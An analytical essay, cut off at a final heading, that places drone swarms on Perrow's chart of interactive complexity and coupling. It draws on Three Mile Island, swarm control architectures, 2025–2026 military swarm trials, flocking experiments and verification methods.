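# Drone swarms on Perrow's chart of interactive complexity and coupling

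## Perrow's chart of interactive complexity and coupling

A drone swarm is a group of drones that adjust to one another, through sensing or communication, while carrying out a shared task. Armed forces are developing swarms for reconnaissance and attack, and engineers have proposed civilian uses such as search and rescue. How a swarm might fail depends on both the drones and the connections between them. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied industrial accidents, devised a chart for judging such connections.

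Perrow's chart has two axes, interactive complexity and coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways; its opposite is linear interaction. A tightly coupled system has little slack in time, sequence or resources, so a failure in one part quickly affects others. A loosely coupled system has enough delay or substitution to absorb a failure, or to let someone correct it, before it spreads. Perrow argued that a system high on both axes will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw, however careful its owners are. His own entries run from nuclear plants to universities. Placing a drone swarm among them takes several separate judgements, all of which depend on his definitions rather than the looser everyday senses of "complex" and "coupled".

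### The accident behind the theory

Perrow began studying the subject in a paper he wrote for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as two names for one property. His *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999) treated them as separate properties, and the chart depends on this distinction.

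The accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, which began to heat up. Emergency pumps started at once, but valves left shut by maintenance workers two days earlier blocked the water. A repair tag covered one of the two lamps that would have shown this. A relief valve opened to release the rising pressure. Eight seconds after the first pumps stopped, according to Ahearne in *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, the reactor shut itself down as designed. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. The lamp in the control room was working but indicated a closed valve because, as Perrow explained, it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

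Four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds: the stopped pumps, the shut valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading lamp. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed summary of Perrow's book, agrees with him that nobody could reasonably have expected the operators to know of any of them. The operators found the shut valves after eight minutes and the stuck relief valve after two hours and twenty minutes. Meanwhile, they saw the water level rising in the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, feared that the tank would fill completely, and cut back the emergency cooling. More than half the core melted. Perrow adds in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that three of the four failures had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

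Ahearne is more critical of the operators. He thinks they did not really understand what went on inside a reactor. Perrow replies that they did what they had learned to do. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the same cooling system in a similar accident in 1977, and some of the manufacturer's engineers shared the fear that led the operators to do it.

### System accidents and component failure accidents

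Based on this case, Perrow distinguished two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence that the designers anticipated. In a system accident, which he also called a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Both start with the failure of a part, and a component failure accident may kill more people than a system accident.

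Much depends here on what "anticipated" means, and Three Mile Island is a hard case. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described the dynamics of such an accident in a report that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977. Perrow still counted the accident as unanticipated. The report was one warning among thousands, and it could have helped the operators only if they had already known which accident they were in. In practice, then, an interaction is unanticipated if the people who design and run the system don't have it in mind, even if someone has described it in a report.

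In the term "normal accident", "normal" refers to the structure of the system, not to how often accidents happen. Utilities filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events at American nuclear plants each year. According to Ohio University, Perrow estimated that about a tenth of these were accidents, and that perhaps 5% or 10% of the accidents were system accidents. That comes to between 15 and 30 system accidents a year, few of which the public would have heard of.

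Perrow used the term "normal accident" narrowly. He excluded the Challenger space shuttle, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each case designers, managers or workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) also excludes the Fukushima meltdown, because the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Writers who applied the theory to weapons have been less strict. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) treats both Challenger and Fukushima as normal accidents. The narrow usage is better for classifying a swarm, because a crash caused by an owner skimping on maintenance is weak evidence about how the drones interact.

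### What makes interactions complex

Linear interactions are those people expect when a system is running normally, and those that are unexpected but easy to see. Perrow's example of the second kind is a crane whose cable fails while the load hangs over a boiler. Nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but the crane operator knows at once what will happen. Complex interactions are unfamiliar or unplanned, and the people in charge either cannot see them or cannot understand them at the time.

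Several features of a system make complex interactions more likely. One is physical closeness between parts that have no working connection. *Normal Accidents* illustrates this with the oil tank and engine of a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where the tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and reached the seal around a shaft that led into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

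Shared components have a similar effect. A chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one process to warm another, but if the heat exchanger between them fails, both processes go wrong at once and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. This is a common-cause failure (Perrow wrote "common-mode"), in which one fault disables many units at once. The usual defence is to add backups, but Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that these extra components were also the main source of such failures.

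Perrow's list also includes interconnected subsystems, feedback loops (especially unfamiliar ones), controls that affect several things at once, scarce substitutes, processes that even specialists only partly understand, and indirect information. At Three Mile Island, for example, no instrument measured the water level in the core. The operators had to infer it from other readings, which were, in Perrow's phrase, "correct, but misleading".

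Interactive complexity has little to do with size or sophistication. Building F-16 fighters is difficult, but Perrow classed it as linear because each step follows the last in a known order. He classed universities as complex, though they use little advanced technology. Most interactions in any system are planned and visible. Ohio University puts the linear share at perhaps 90% in the systems most prone to system accidents and 99% in others. No system is entirely linear, because its surroundings affect many of its parts at once. A swarm of a thousand drones is therefore more complex than a swarm of ten only if the extra drones add interactions that nobody planned or can follow.

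### What makes coupling tight

Perrow borrowed "coupling" from mechanics, where tight coupling means two items have no give between them. His criteria for tight coupling concern what people can still do after something fails.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The process cannot wait | Delay is possible |
| Sequence | The order of steps is fixed | The order can change |
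| Method | Only one way leads to the goal | Other ways exist |
| Slack | Few spare supplies, machines or people | Spares to draw on |
| Buffers and backups | Only those the designers built in | Also those people find on the spot |
| Substitutes | Few, and designed in | Often available by luck |

Time is the easiest of these to measure. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow noted that the margin was fifteen or even thirty minutes in other firms' reactor designs. All of these plants were tightly coupled compared with a factory, but an operator with half an hour, unlike one with two minutes, can test a guess and abandon it.

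The last two rows of the table are also matters of degree. During the recovery at Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One soon failed under the radiation, but the other ran for days. Loosely coupled systems routinely allow such improvisation, whereas a reactor allows it only by luck. The comfortable margin in loosely coupled systems also makes designers complacent, and they often neglect to install even obvious safety devices.

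Coupling also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A single nuclear plant is tightly coupled, but Perrow described the nuclear industry as a loosely coupled collection of utilities, manufacturers and regulators. This loose coupling protected each plant from disturbances at the others. It also hindered the spread of warnings, and the operators at Three Mile Island did not learn the lesson of Davis-Besse in time.

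### The four quadrants

The two axes form four quadrants. Perrow placed systems in them by judgement rather than measurement, and critics have faulted the method for this.

A dam is linear and tightly coupled. When part of it fails, engineers can understand what is happening but cannot keep the failure from spreading to other parts. The post office is also linear, but it is loosely coupled because letters can wait and another clerk or route can usually take them. A university is complex because its members affect one another in unplanned ways, but it is loosely coupled because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Such systems are the most susceptible to system accidents. They are also hard to command because, in Perrow's view, complexity calls for local authority and tight coupling calls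 for central authority.

A system can be high on one axis and low on the other, as the dam and the university are. Its position can also change. Perrow reports that separation rules and narrow air lanes loosened the coupling of air traffic control, and that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine. The axes are not fully independent, however. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, by safety researchers at MIT, argues that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. Perrow's own lists also overlap, since a shortage of substitutes appears under both headings. A swarm's owner could therefore count the same spare drones twice, once as evidence of looser coupling and once as evidence of more linear interactions.

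A system's position on the chart shows how susceptible it is to system accidents, not how much harm they would do. Perrow ranked catastrophic potential separately, according to the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s review of the book (1985). He put nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and accidents with recombinant DNA at the top, and chemical plants and shipping, whose accidents would normally kill hundreds, some way behind. The two rankings can differ widely. Dams sit in the linear half of the chart, yet three thousand people died without warning at the Vaiont dam in Italy. Bhopal, which Perrow classed as a component failure accident, killed between 4,000 and 10,000. The American government later counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over twenty years that had the same catastrophic potential but lacked the other conditions, such as the wind and a crowded neighbourhood, that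 made Bhopal so deadly.

### Questions to ask of a swarm

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes autonomous weapons as likely to be both highly complex and very tightly coupled. That may hold for the class as a whole, but a swarm consists of many similar and often cheap units, and by Perrow's criteria of slack and substitution it looks far more like a post office than a nuclear reactor.

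To place a drone swarm on either axis, an analyst first needs to know whether the drones adjust to one another in flight or each follow their own planned route, and how much they decide among themselves and how much an operator decides for them.

For interactive complexity:

- Which collective behaviours did the designers intend the drones' local rules to produce, and under what conditions have they observed them?
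- What can pass between drones merely because they fly close together or use the same radio channel?
- Can one drone's reaction to its neighbours return to it as a new disturbance?
- Does the operator's screen display what the drones are doing, or only what someone last ordered them to do?

For coupling:

- When a drone fails, can the others wait, change the order of their tasks or reach the goal another way?
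- What if the faulty drone keeps flying and its neighbours keep responding to it?
- Can a spare take over in the time available?
- Would the spare carry the same fault, because it runs the same software or relies on the same navigation signal?

The answers affect who should have the authority to intervene and how quickly that person could use it. They may also change when an opposing swarm arrives, because the two swarms begin reacting to each other and have to be analysed as one system. The possible harm has to be judged separately, based on what the drones carry, who is underneath them, and whether commanders send them more readily because no pilot is at risk.

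## Identifying what kind of swarm is being classified

Companies, journalists and armed forces use the word "swarm" for systems that belong in quite different places on Perrow's chart. In some, the drones don't interact after take-off, while in others each drone's course depends from second to second on what its neighbours are doing. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) criticise similar vagueness in debates about military AI. They argue that people should name the exact system they mean, because a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another.

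*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reserves the term "true swarms" for drones that operate autonomously, exchange sensor data and adapt their behaviour to it. Kayser and Pletsch judge that most of the swarms at public shows and military demonstrations did not qualify, because the drones were remotely piloted or followed a pre-programmed formation and route.

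A broader definition of "swarm" works better for studying accidents. It includes any drones that adjust to one another, even if a person picks every target, because a fault in one drone can affect the others through those adjustments.

### Six ways to control a group of drones

In a mass launch, each drone has its own pilot or receives its route before take-off, and it sends nothing to the other drones, so the group is not a swarm, whatever its size. Losing a radio link affects only one drone, which then lands, turns back or carries on, depending on its programming. The drones may still collide or crowd the same radio channel, but otherwise they barely interact, so the group is linear and loosely coupled.

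In a drone light show, software on the ground works out every drone's path in advance, and each drone follows its path using satellite navigation and a shared clock. The ground station sends little more than commands to start, pause or land, and the drones don't need to communicate with one another. A drone that loses contact with the ground can often still finish its path, but one that drifts off its path is more dangerous because its neighbours do not move out of the way. The interactions are linear, since the designers know where every drone should be at every moment. In a dense formation, the fixed timing and order make the coupling fairly tight.

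In what Kayser and Pletsch call a centralised swarm, one operator directs the whole group from a control station, which sends orders to every drone and receives positions, video and fault messages. The interactions are easier to follow than in most swarms because they all pass through the station. If one drone loses its link, the operator can give its task to another. But the station is a single point of failure, so if it fails or an enemy jams its channel, every drone loses direction at once.

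A leader drone can do part of the operator's work. It receives the orders or carries the route and broadcasts its position and heading, while the followers keep a set distance from it. Larger groups may have a leader for each subgroup and a controller above the leaders. A follower that loses the leader's signal may hold its last course, hover or head home. If the leader crashes, either a designated successor starts broadcasting or every follower falls back on its lost-link programming at the same moment. Wood and colleagues list the behaviour of drones cut off from their swarm or its leader among the problems of swarming, above all when the drones carry weapons. The leader's errors reach all the followers, but a follower's errors may not spread, so the coupling runs mainly from leader to followers.

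Drones can also make decisions together by voting or by auction. In a vote, each drone broadcasts its preference, such as which of two valleys to search, and all of them adopt the winner. In an auction, each drone broadcasts how much flying time or battery charge it would need for a task, and the lowest bid wins. No drone is in charge, so the group can carry on when any one of them stops transmitting. But the group depends on exchanging messages, and if hills or jamming cut it in two, each half may hold its own vote and reach a different result. One drone's message can change the task of any other, which makes the interactions more complex than under a single operator.

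Some groups use no orders, votes or bids. Each drone responds only to the few neighbours it can sense or hear, for instance by keeping its distance and matching their direction, and the group's motion results from these responses. The group has no leader to lose, and a drone that loses one neighbour responds to those that remain, although a group that spreads out too far may split. Kayser and Pletsch quote the researcher Maaike Verbruggen, who says decentralised swarms are attractive mainly because they rely less on constant communication with the operator and so need less bandwidth. Kayser and Pletsch also warn of error cascades, in which one drone's malfunction changes the behaviour of other drones or even of the whole swarm. A group steered only by local rules is the least linear of these arrangements. Its coupling is harder to judge, because the links that let it absorb a loss can also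 spread a fault.

Real systems often combine several of these methods. An operator may choose the targets, an auction may assign them to drones, and local rules may keep the drones apart on the way. Some products also offer a choice. Kayser and Pletsch describe BUMIN, a swarm system from the Turkish company STM, whose communications can be centralised or distributed. The same drones could therefore belong in different places on the chart from one mission to the next.

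### An auction with three drones

Suppose drones A, B and C have to visit three targets. Each drone calculates its flying time to every target, in minutes, and broadcasts the results, so all three have the same table of times.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The drones then find the lowest number in the table, assign that drone to that target, remove both from the table, and repeat. The lowest number is 2, so A takes target 1. The lowest remaining number is C's 5, so C takes target 2. That leaves B with target 3, eight minutes away. The total flying time is 15 minutes. Each drone can work out all the assignments from its own copy of the table, so no drone has to announce them.

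A planner that compared all six possible assignments would do better by sending A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3, which takes 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 minutes. The auction misses this solution because A takes its nearest target, which saves A one minute but makes B fly for eight minutes instead of three. More elaborate auctions, in which the drones revise their bids over several rounds, can find the assignment with the shortest total flight time, but they need more messages.

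If A crashes just after the auction, B and C stop hearing from it and rerun the auction with their own two rows. B takes target 1, C keeps target 2, and target 3 goes unvisited. Losing A has also changed B's task, which the designers may have intended if target 1 is worth as much as target 3.

The outcome is worse if A is intact and jamming has only silenced its radio. B and C receive nothing from A, so B turns towards target 1 as before, but A is already on its way there. Two drones arrive at target 1 and none at target 3, although there are enough drones for all three targets and each has followed its rules. Designers could make the drones wait longer before holding a new auction, which would give a silent drone time to regain contact, but the swarm would then take longer to respond to a real loss. The waiting time therefore affects both of Perrow's axes, because a longer wait adds slack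 and makes the drones less likely to act on different versions of the table.

### Swarms in use and on trial in 2025 and 2026

Makers and buyers supply most of the public information about current military swarms, so it helps to separate what they say a system can do from what witnesses have seen it do.

Auterion, a drone software company, held one of the best-described demonstrations on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of Katrina Manson's August report for Bloomberg, describes it. Five quadcopters took off and formed a V. Using the lead drone's camera image on a handheld screen, the operator selected five patches of pixels on a Cold War tank, then lifted a red safety cover and pressed a button. From that point the drones flew themselves, each locked on to its own patch and able to follow the tank if it moved. They crossed 200 metres and hit the side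 of the tank one after another. They carried chalk charges instead of explosives, and the tank survived.

In this demonstration, one operator directed the group while a lead drone supplied the picture. The operator chose all five points and pressed the button, after which the drones behaved much like five separate guided missiles. This showed that one person can start a coordinated attack with a single command. A harder test of swarming would have been to knock out one drone on the way and see whether another took over its point.

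Auterion had used live explosives in Florida earlier in the year. According to the company's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, a single operator assigned objectives and authorised the strikes, and three drones then hit three different targets. Defense and Munitions reports that the company's Nemyx software, on its own, navigated, kept the drones in formation and out of one another's way, and guided them on the final approach. Keeping formation and avoiding one another are forms of mutual adjustment, so the group was a swarm in the wider sense, although a person chose what it attacked. Because the targets were inflatable tanks, the test is better evidence of how the operator and the software divided the work than of what the warheads would do to a real tank, though the company says they can defeat heavy armour.

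In Ukraine, by contrast, drones with Auterion's technology attack autonomously but one at a time, InternetUA notes. Lorenz Meier, the company's chief executive, says there have been 6,000 of these single-drone strikes. Auterion has also controlled two swarms of 11 drones each, and it is one of 27 companies that the Pentagon selected for Swarm Forge, a contest to develop autonomous swarms. An official working on the contest told Manson that no company could yet do everything required, so the Pentagon expects to combine the work of several. Some links in such a swarm would connect software from different makers.

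Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe how drones connected by Ukraine's own swarm software, from Swarmer, are meant to work. The drones share information, and software helps determine which of them is best placed to continue the mission, based on location, payload and chances of survival. A human operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Choosing a drone this way resembles using the cost table in the auction, but with more than flying time in each cell. A central computer could make this choice, or the drones could make it by bidding, and the two designs would fail in different ways.

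Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems, present this sequence as a scene for readers to imagine rather than a record of a particular mission. They also report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many of them under jamming. This is strong evidence that Ukrainian units use the software but weaker evidence of swarming, because the software could support a mission without several drones dividing up the tasks among themselves.

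The Swedish strike test that made news in September 2026 used a single drone, not a swarm, and the drone relied on a map drawn by people (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article, dates the flight to January. The drone, built by BAE Systems and running software from the Swedish startup Scaleout, detected several objects on a snowy test range. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits and started it with a button, and a standby pilot never had to intervene.

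The drone tested in Downing (2026), *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, kept its link open throughout, although the headline advertised attack drones with "zero external comms". The flight showed that onboard software could find, rank and attack a target without help, but not that the drone could do so safely with nobody able to reach it. Flying several of these drones together would not make them a swarm. If they didn't communicate, each might rank the same vehicle highest and attack it, the kind of duplication an auction is meant to prevent.

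Sweden has a swarm programme. SOFX's *Sweden to Test Advanced Drone Swarm Technology in March* (2025) reported the government's announcement of a system, developed with the arms manufacturer Saab, that would let up to 100 drones of different sizes operate autonomously on reconnaissance and similar tasks. The army planned to test it in an exercise that March. The figure of 100 is the intended capacity, and the announcement did not specify the control architecture. Sweden has since bought a smaller combination, described in Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*, in which a reconnaissance drone finds a target and an attack drone strikes it, with the manufacturer's software linking the two. Because the roles are fixed, losing the reconnaissance drone would leave the attack drone without its source of targets, and a spare attack drone would not make up for that.

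The Pentagon's software for mixed fleets is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, or DIU (2026), announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The software is meant to turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch input into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles, regardless of manufacturer. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with current practice, in which each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. It will publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). One operator commanding a mixed fleet is still the goal of a competition, and the announcement doesn't show that any unit can do it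 in combat.

One such orchestrator, Fury, shows what the architecture might look like. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, Fury is advertised as giving each vehicle its task, combining the vehicles' video and position reports into one picture, and redirecting the others when one finds the target. This is central control with a layer of software between the operator and the vehicles. The software saves the operator a great deal of work, but it could also misread an order and pass the mistake to every vehicle at once. The general in charge of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group said in DIU's announcement that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. Designers would have to meet that requirement in the software and the display, because an operator who sees only a summary may not notice a misread order.

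### Where the system ends

A swarm's place on the chart can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn, just as a nuclear plant and the nuclear industry belong in different places. Scaleout, in an account of its trials at Karlskoga in Sweden, calls its drone software part of "a tightly coupled system" of perception, reasoning and control that has to work in real time. That fairly describes the parts inside one aircraft, but leaves open how tightly several such aircraft would be coupled to one another. Fink and Westlake draw a much wider boundary and treat autonomy as one part of an operation that also includes gathering intelligence, checking data, planning missions and accounting for them afterwards. With a boundary that wide, an outdated target list counts as a failure inside the system, and almost any armed swarm looks complex.

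Unless stated otherwise, the system classified here consists of the drones, their links, their software and their operators. Satellite navigation, intelligence, higher command and the enemy are outside it, although any of them can disturb it. The system in the Maryland demonstration therefore includes the person who marked the tank. An analyst who counted only the five quadcopters would see five nearly independent machines after the button press, and would miss that marking the tank was the one step where a single mistake could have misdirected them all.

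## Judging complexity: collective behaviour that designers intend

When a group of drones is steered only by local rules, no drone's program contains the pattern that the group flies. Engineers call such patterns emergent. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) distinguishes them from collective behaviour, which is anything that several robots do together, by whatever means. A light show that draws a bird in the sky is collective but not emergent, because software on the ground has prescribed every drone's place in it. A flock is designed emergence if its designers chose the local rules to produce flocking. Emergence alone does not put a group on the complex side of Perrow's chart. Perrow's complex interactions are unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden, and a designed flock may be none of these, depending on how well the people responsible for it know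 what behaviour the rules will produce.

### How three rules produce a flock

The standard rules date from a 1987 computer graphics paper by Craig Reynolds. Under repulsion, a drone moves away from neighbours that are too close. Under attraction, it moves towards neighbours that are further off. Under alignment, it turns to match its neighbours' direction. Every drone applies all three rules again and again, and in their general form they change its velocity (its speed and direction) like this:

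new velocity = old velocity + *r* × repulsion + *a* × attraction + *m* × alignment

Repulsion is an arrow pointing away from drones that are too close, and attraction is an arrow pointing towards the neighbours' average position. Alignment is the neighbours' average velocity minus the drone's own. The multipliers *r*, *a* and *m*, called gains, set how strongly each rule acts.

Suppose three drones are flying north side by side and the one on the right turns east. At the next update, its neighbour turns partly east. The third drone may be too far away to sense the first, but it turns after its neighbour does. Meanwhile, the other two draw the first drone back towards north. After enough updates, all three share a heading between north and east, although nobody sent them that heading.

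To measure how well a flock is aligned, researchers represent each drone's direction of travel by an arrow of length one, add the arrows together, and divide the length of the result by the number of drones:

*P* = |**e**₁ + **e**₂ + … + **e**ₙ| / *n*

This measure is called polarisation, and it is an example of what physicists call an order parameter. It is 1 when all the drones fly the same way and 0 when their headings cancel out. If two of four drones head north and two head east, the arrows add up to two units north and two units east. Their sum has length √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, and dividing by four gives about 0.71. Ten drones with random headings would average about 0.28 rather than 0.

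Polarisation does not measure spacing. Four drones flying north score 1 whether they are a kilometre apart or about to touch, so researchers usually also measure how far the group has spread and how close any two drones have come.

### Ten drones and one variable gain

In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) tested how a flock changes when its designers turn a single gain up or down. They flew ten half-kilogram quadcopters near Bordeaux in April 2025, inside a virtual circle 50 metres across, in gusts of up to 33 km/h. Each drone responded only to the two neighbours that influenced it most at that moment, an idea taken from studies of fish. Attraction turned into repulsion when a neighbour came closer than a set distance, and the drones had no other protection against hitting one another.

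The rules were local, but the drones still depended on a ground control centre. Each drone had its own control program, which sent it commands through the control centre of the drone-show company that supplied the aircraft. The experiment is therefore good evidence about flocking rules but provides little evidence about whether a flock could operate without a ground station.

The researchers held the attraction gain at 0.5 and raised the alignment gain from 0.025 to 0.4 in small steps, one a minute. At low values the drones stayed together but flew in different directions, which the researchers call "swarming". At high values they flew in the same direction, which the researchers call "schooling". The drones changed from swarming to schooling between 0.1 and 0.2, where polarisation also fluctuated most. Such a sharp reorganisation is a phase transition, like the freezing of water.

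In simulation, with 100 runs at each value, the transition came at a lower value, between 0.05 and 0.075, and polarisation had levelled off by 0.1. A designer who trusted the simulation could have chosen 0.1 as a safely aligned setting and put the real drones at the edge of the unstable region. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to their simplified model of how the aircraft move. Wind, radio delays and transmission errors also added noise to the real flights. The flights at 0.175 broke the trend, plausibly because there were few of them and the setting was so close to the transition.

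A separate test alternated the alignment gain between 0.075 and 0.4. Across trials, the flock took about 5 seconds to line up and three times as long, about 15 seconds, to fall out of line. This is probably because a high gain forces the drones into line, but when the gain is lowered, small disturbances take time to pull them out of it. In one run through the transition region, a step up in the gain made polarisation drop sharply before it recovered. An operator who saw the drop might conclude that the command had failed and reverse it.

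The researchers then flew an eleventh drone at the centre of the flock, whose members had a rule for avoiding it. With the gain at 0.225, just above the transition region, a head-on approach made the whole flock turn together, and polarisation fell steeply. An approach from the side also lowered polarisation. Both times the flock was well aligned again within five or six seconds. The intruder also split the flock into an upper and a lower group, which rejoined about five seconds after it left. At high alignment gains, the drones split in this way while mostly keeping a common heading.

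In simulations, flocks near the transition opened wide gaps for the intruder and recovered faster than strongly aligned flocks, which is a reason to operate flocks near the transition deliberately. But the intruder also brought the closest pair of drones in these flocks much nearer together, and the flight data were too noisy to confirm or rule this out. This uncertainty is important because repulsion was the only safeguard against collisions.

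### Why a small change in gain affects the whole flock

Wind, position errors and the pull of moving neighbours keep turning drones off the common course, while alignment keeps turning them back. But alignment also makes drones copy one another's errors. Suppose a gust turns one drone by one degree, which makes its neighbours turn by *k* degrees between them. Their turns cause further turns of *k* × *k* degrees, and so on. For any *k* below 1, the turns add up to

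1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 degrees to 2.5. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 increases the total from less than 7 degrees to 20. Each drone's response changes by the same amount in both cases, but near the threshold most of the total comes from drones responding to other drones' responses. A real flock doesn't follow this sum exactly, and in a group of ten the chain of responses soon ends because no drones are left to respond. Past the transition the effect weakens again, because neighbours that are already aligned draw a straying drone back.

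This also explains why observing an undisturbed flock can show how it would react to a disturbance. In many physical systems, the state with the largest spontaneous fluctuations also responds most strongly to a push from outside. Verdoucq and colleagues used this relation to find the sensitive region by measuring how much polarisation varied at each setting.

The region moves when the flock grows. In simulations, increasing the flock from ten drones to 20 roughly doubled the alignment gain needed for the same polarisation and made the transition sharper. An operator who adds ten drones without changing the gain could turn an aligned flock into a disordered one, even though every drone still works and follows the same rules.

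### What designers can learn from the rules alone

Programmers write instructions for individual robots but want a result from the group. According to *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), they often get it by trial and error. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) gives an example that shows why. Each robot has one sensor, which detects only whether another robot is somewhere in the cone ahead. The robot turns as hard as it can one way when it detects another robot and the other way when it doesn't. Under the right conditions, the robots end up following one another around a circle, although they have no instruction to form one.

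Inferring the rule from the behaviour is no easier. Six dots moving around a ring could be robots obeying that rule, robots with an explicit formula for circles, objects on fixed paths, or parts of a single merry-go-round. Vega and Nowzari conclude that two observers who know different things about the same system can disagree about whether its behaviour is emergent. Perrow's complexity also depends on knowledge, but on that of the people who design and run the system, so a pattern that surprises a bystander may be entirely linear.

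Simulation is the most direct way to find out what a set of rules will do, but it covers only the cases somebody runs. In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) simulated robots fetching items in a small warehouse. In 500 seconds, 5 robots delivered 9 items, 50 delivered 56 and 100 delivered 74, but 150 delivered only 69. Anyone who had stopped at 100 robots would have concluded that adding more always helps. Milner and colleagues complain that researchers often treat such scalability as a built-in property of swarms without testing it.

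Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judged testing and simulation insufficient on their own and surveyed mathematical alternatives. One of the main alternatives is model checking, in which an engineer describes the robots in a simplified model, states a requirement (for instance, that no two robots ever occupy the same square), and has software examine every situation the model can reach. A probabilistic version calculates how likely the robots are to meet the requirement. If the software finds no violation, there is none in the model, but the real robots may still do things the model leaves out.

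Swarms are difficult to check because they can be in so many situations. If each drone can be in ten states, three drones have 1,000 combinations and ten drones have ten billion. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that one line of research, whose models stayed very close to the robots' control programs, could check only swarms of fewer than four robots. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to simplify the problem. If the ten drones are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which of them is in which state, and the ten billion combinations fall to 92,378. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) applied symmetry to swarm navigation. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) instead modelled the swarm as a whole and used simulations to supply the model's numerical values. A whole-swarm model can be much smaller, but if it records only how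 many robots are doing each task, it cannot show that two particular robots will collide.

These methods suit different questions. *AERoS* (2023), a procedure for assuring emergent behaviour, recommends simulation or physical trials for the effects of a faulty motor, because the physics of a dragging wheel is hard to model formally. It recommends probabilistic checking for questions such as how long robots stay in each mode of behaviour.

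A proof for swarms of any size would be stronger than any of these checks, but *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes verification for an arbitrary number of components as unachievable for all but the simplest models. Such a proof can still work for a narrow property. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), drones claim places in a formation, and each claim loses half its strength at fixed intervals unless its owner renews it. After seven intervals without renewal, less than 1% is left. The paper proves that a destroyed drone's claims fade for every swarm size, every network layout and every pattern of lost messages. It also acknowledges that two drones competing for a place may settle the dispute differently if one has missed a message. The proof does not guarantee that the surviving drones will form the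 intended shape.

Designers can also leave some of the checking until the drones are in the air. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) had each of eight drones calculate, every half second, a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds. The drones broadcast their boxes, and any drone whose box overlapped another's braked and hovered. The researchers then ordered all the drones to the same point. The check detected all 140 collisions they tried to force, on average 3.2 seconds before impact.

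It did so even though only about 60% of the messages arrived. The researchers reasoned that a drone with five chances to receive a warning would miss all of them only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). This calculation assumes that losses are independent, which would be false under jamming. The onboard computers could in theory have handled 3,968 drones, but the radio channel would have clogged with far fewer. Delays varied far more on two of the eight drones than on the others, although all had identical hardware and software, and the researchers did not establish why. Even when the check works, it determines only whether drones will collide. Drones can avoid collisions and still stop carrying out their mission, as when all eight hover until someone on the ground clears them.

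### Whether designed emergence is complexity in Perrow's sense

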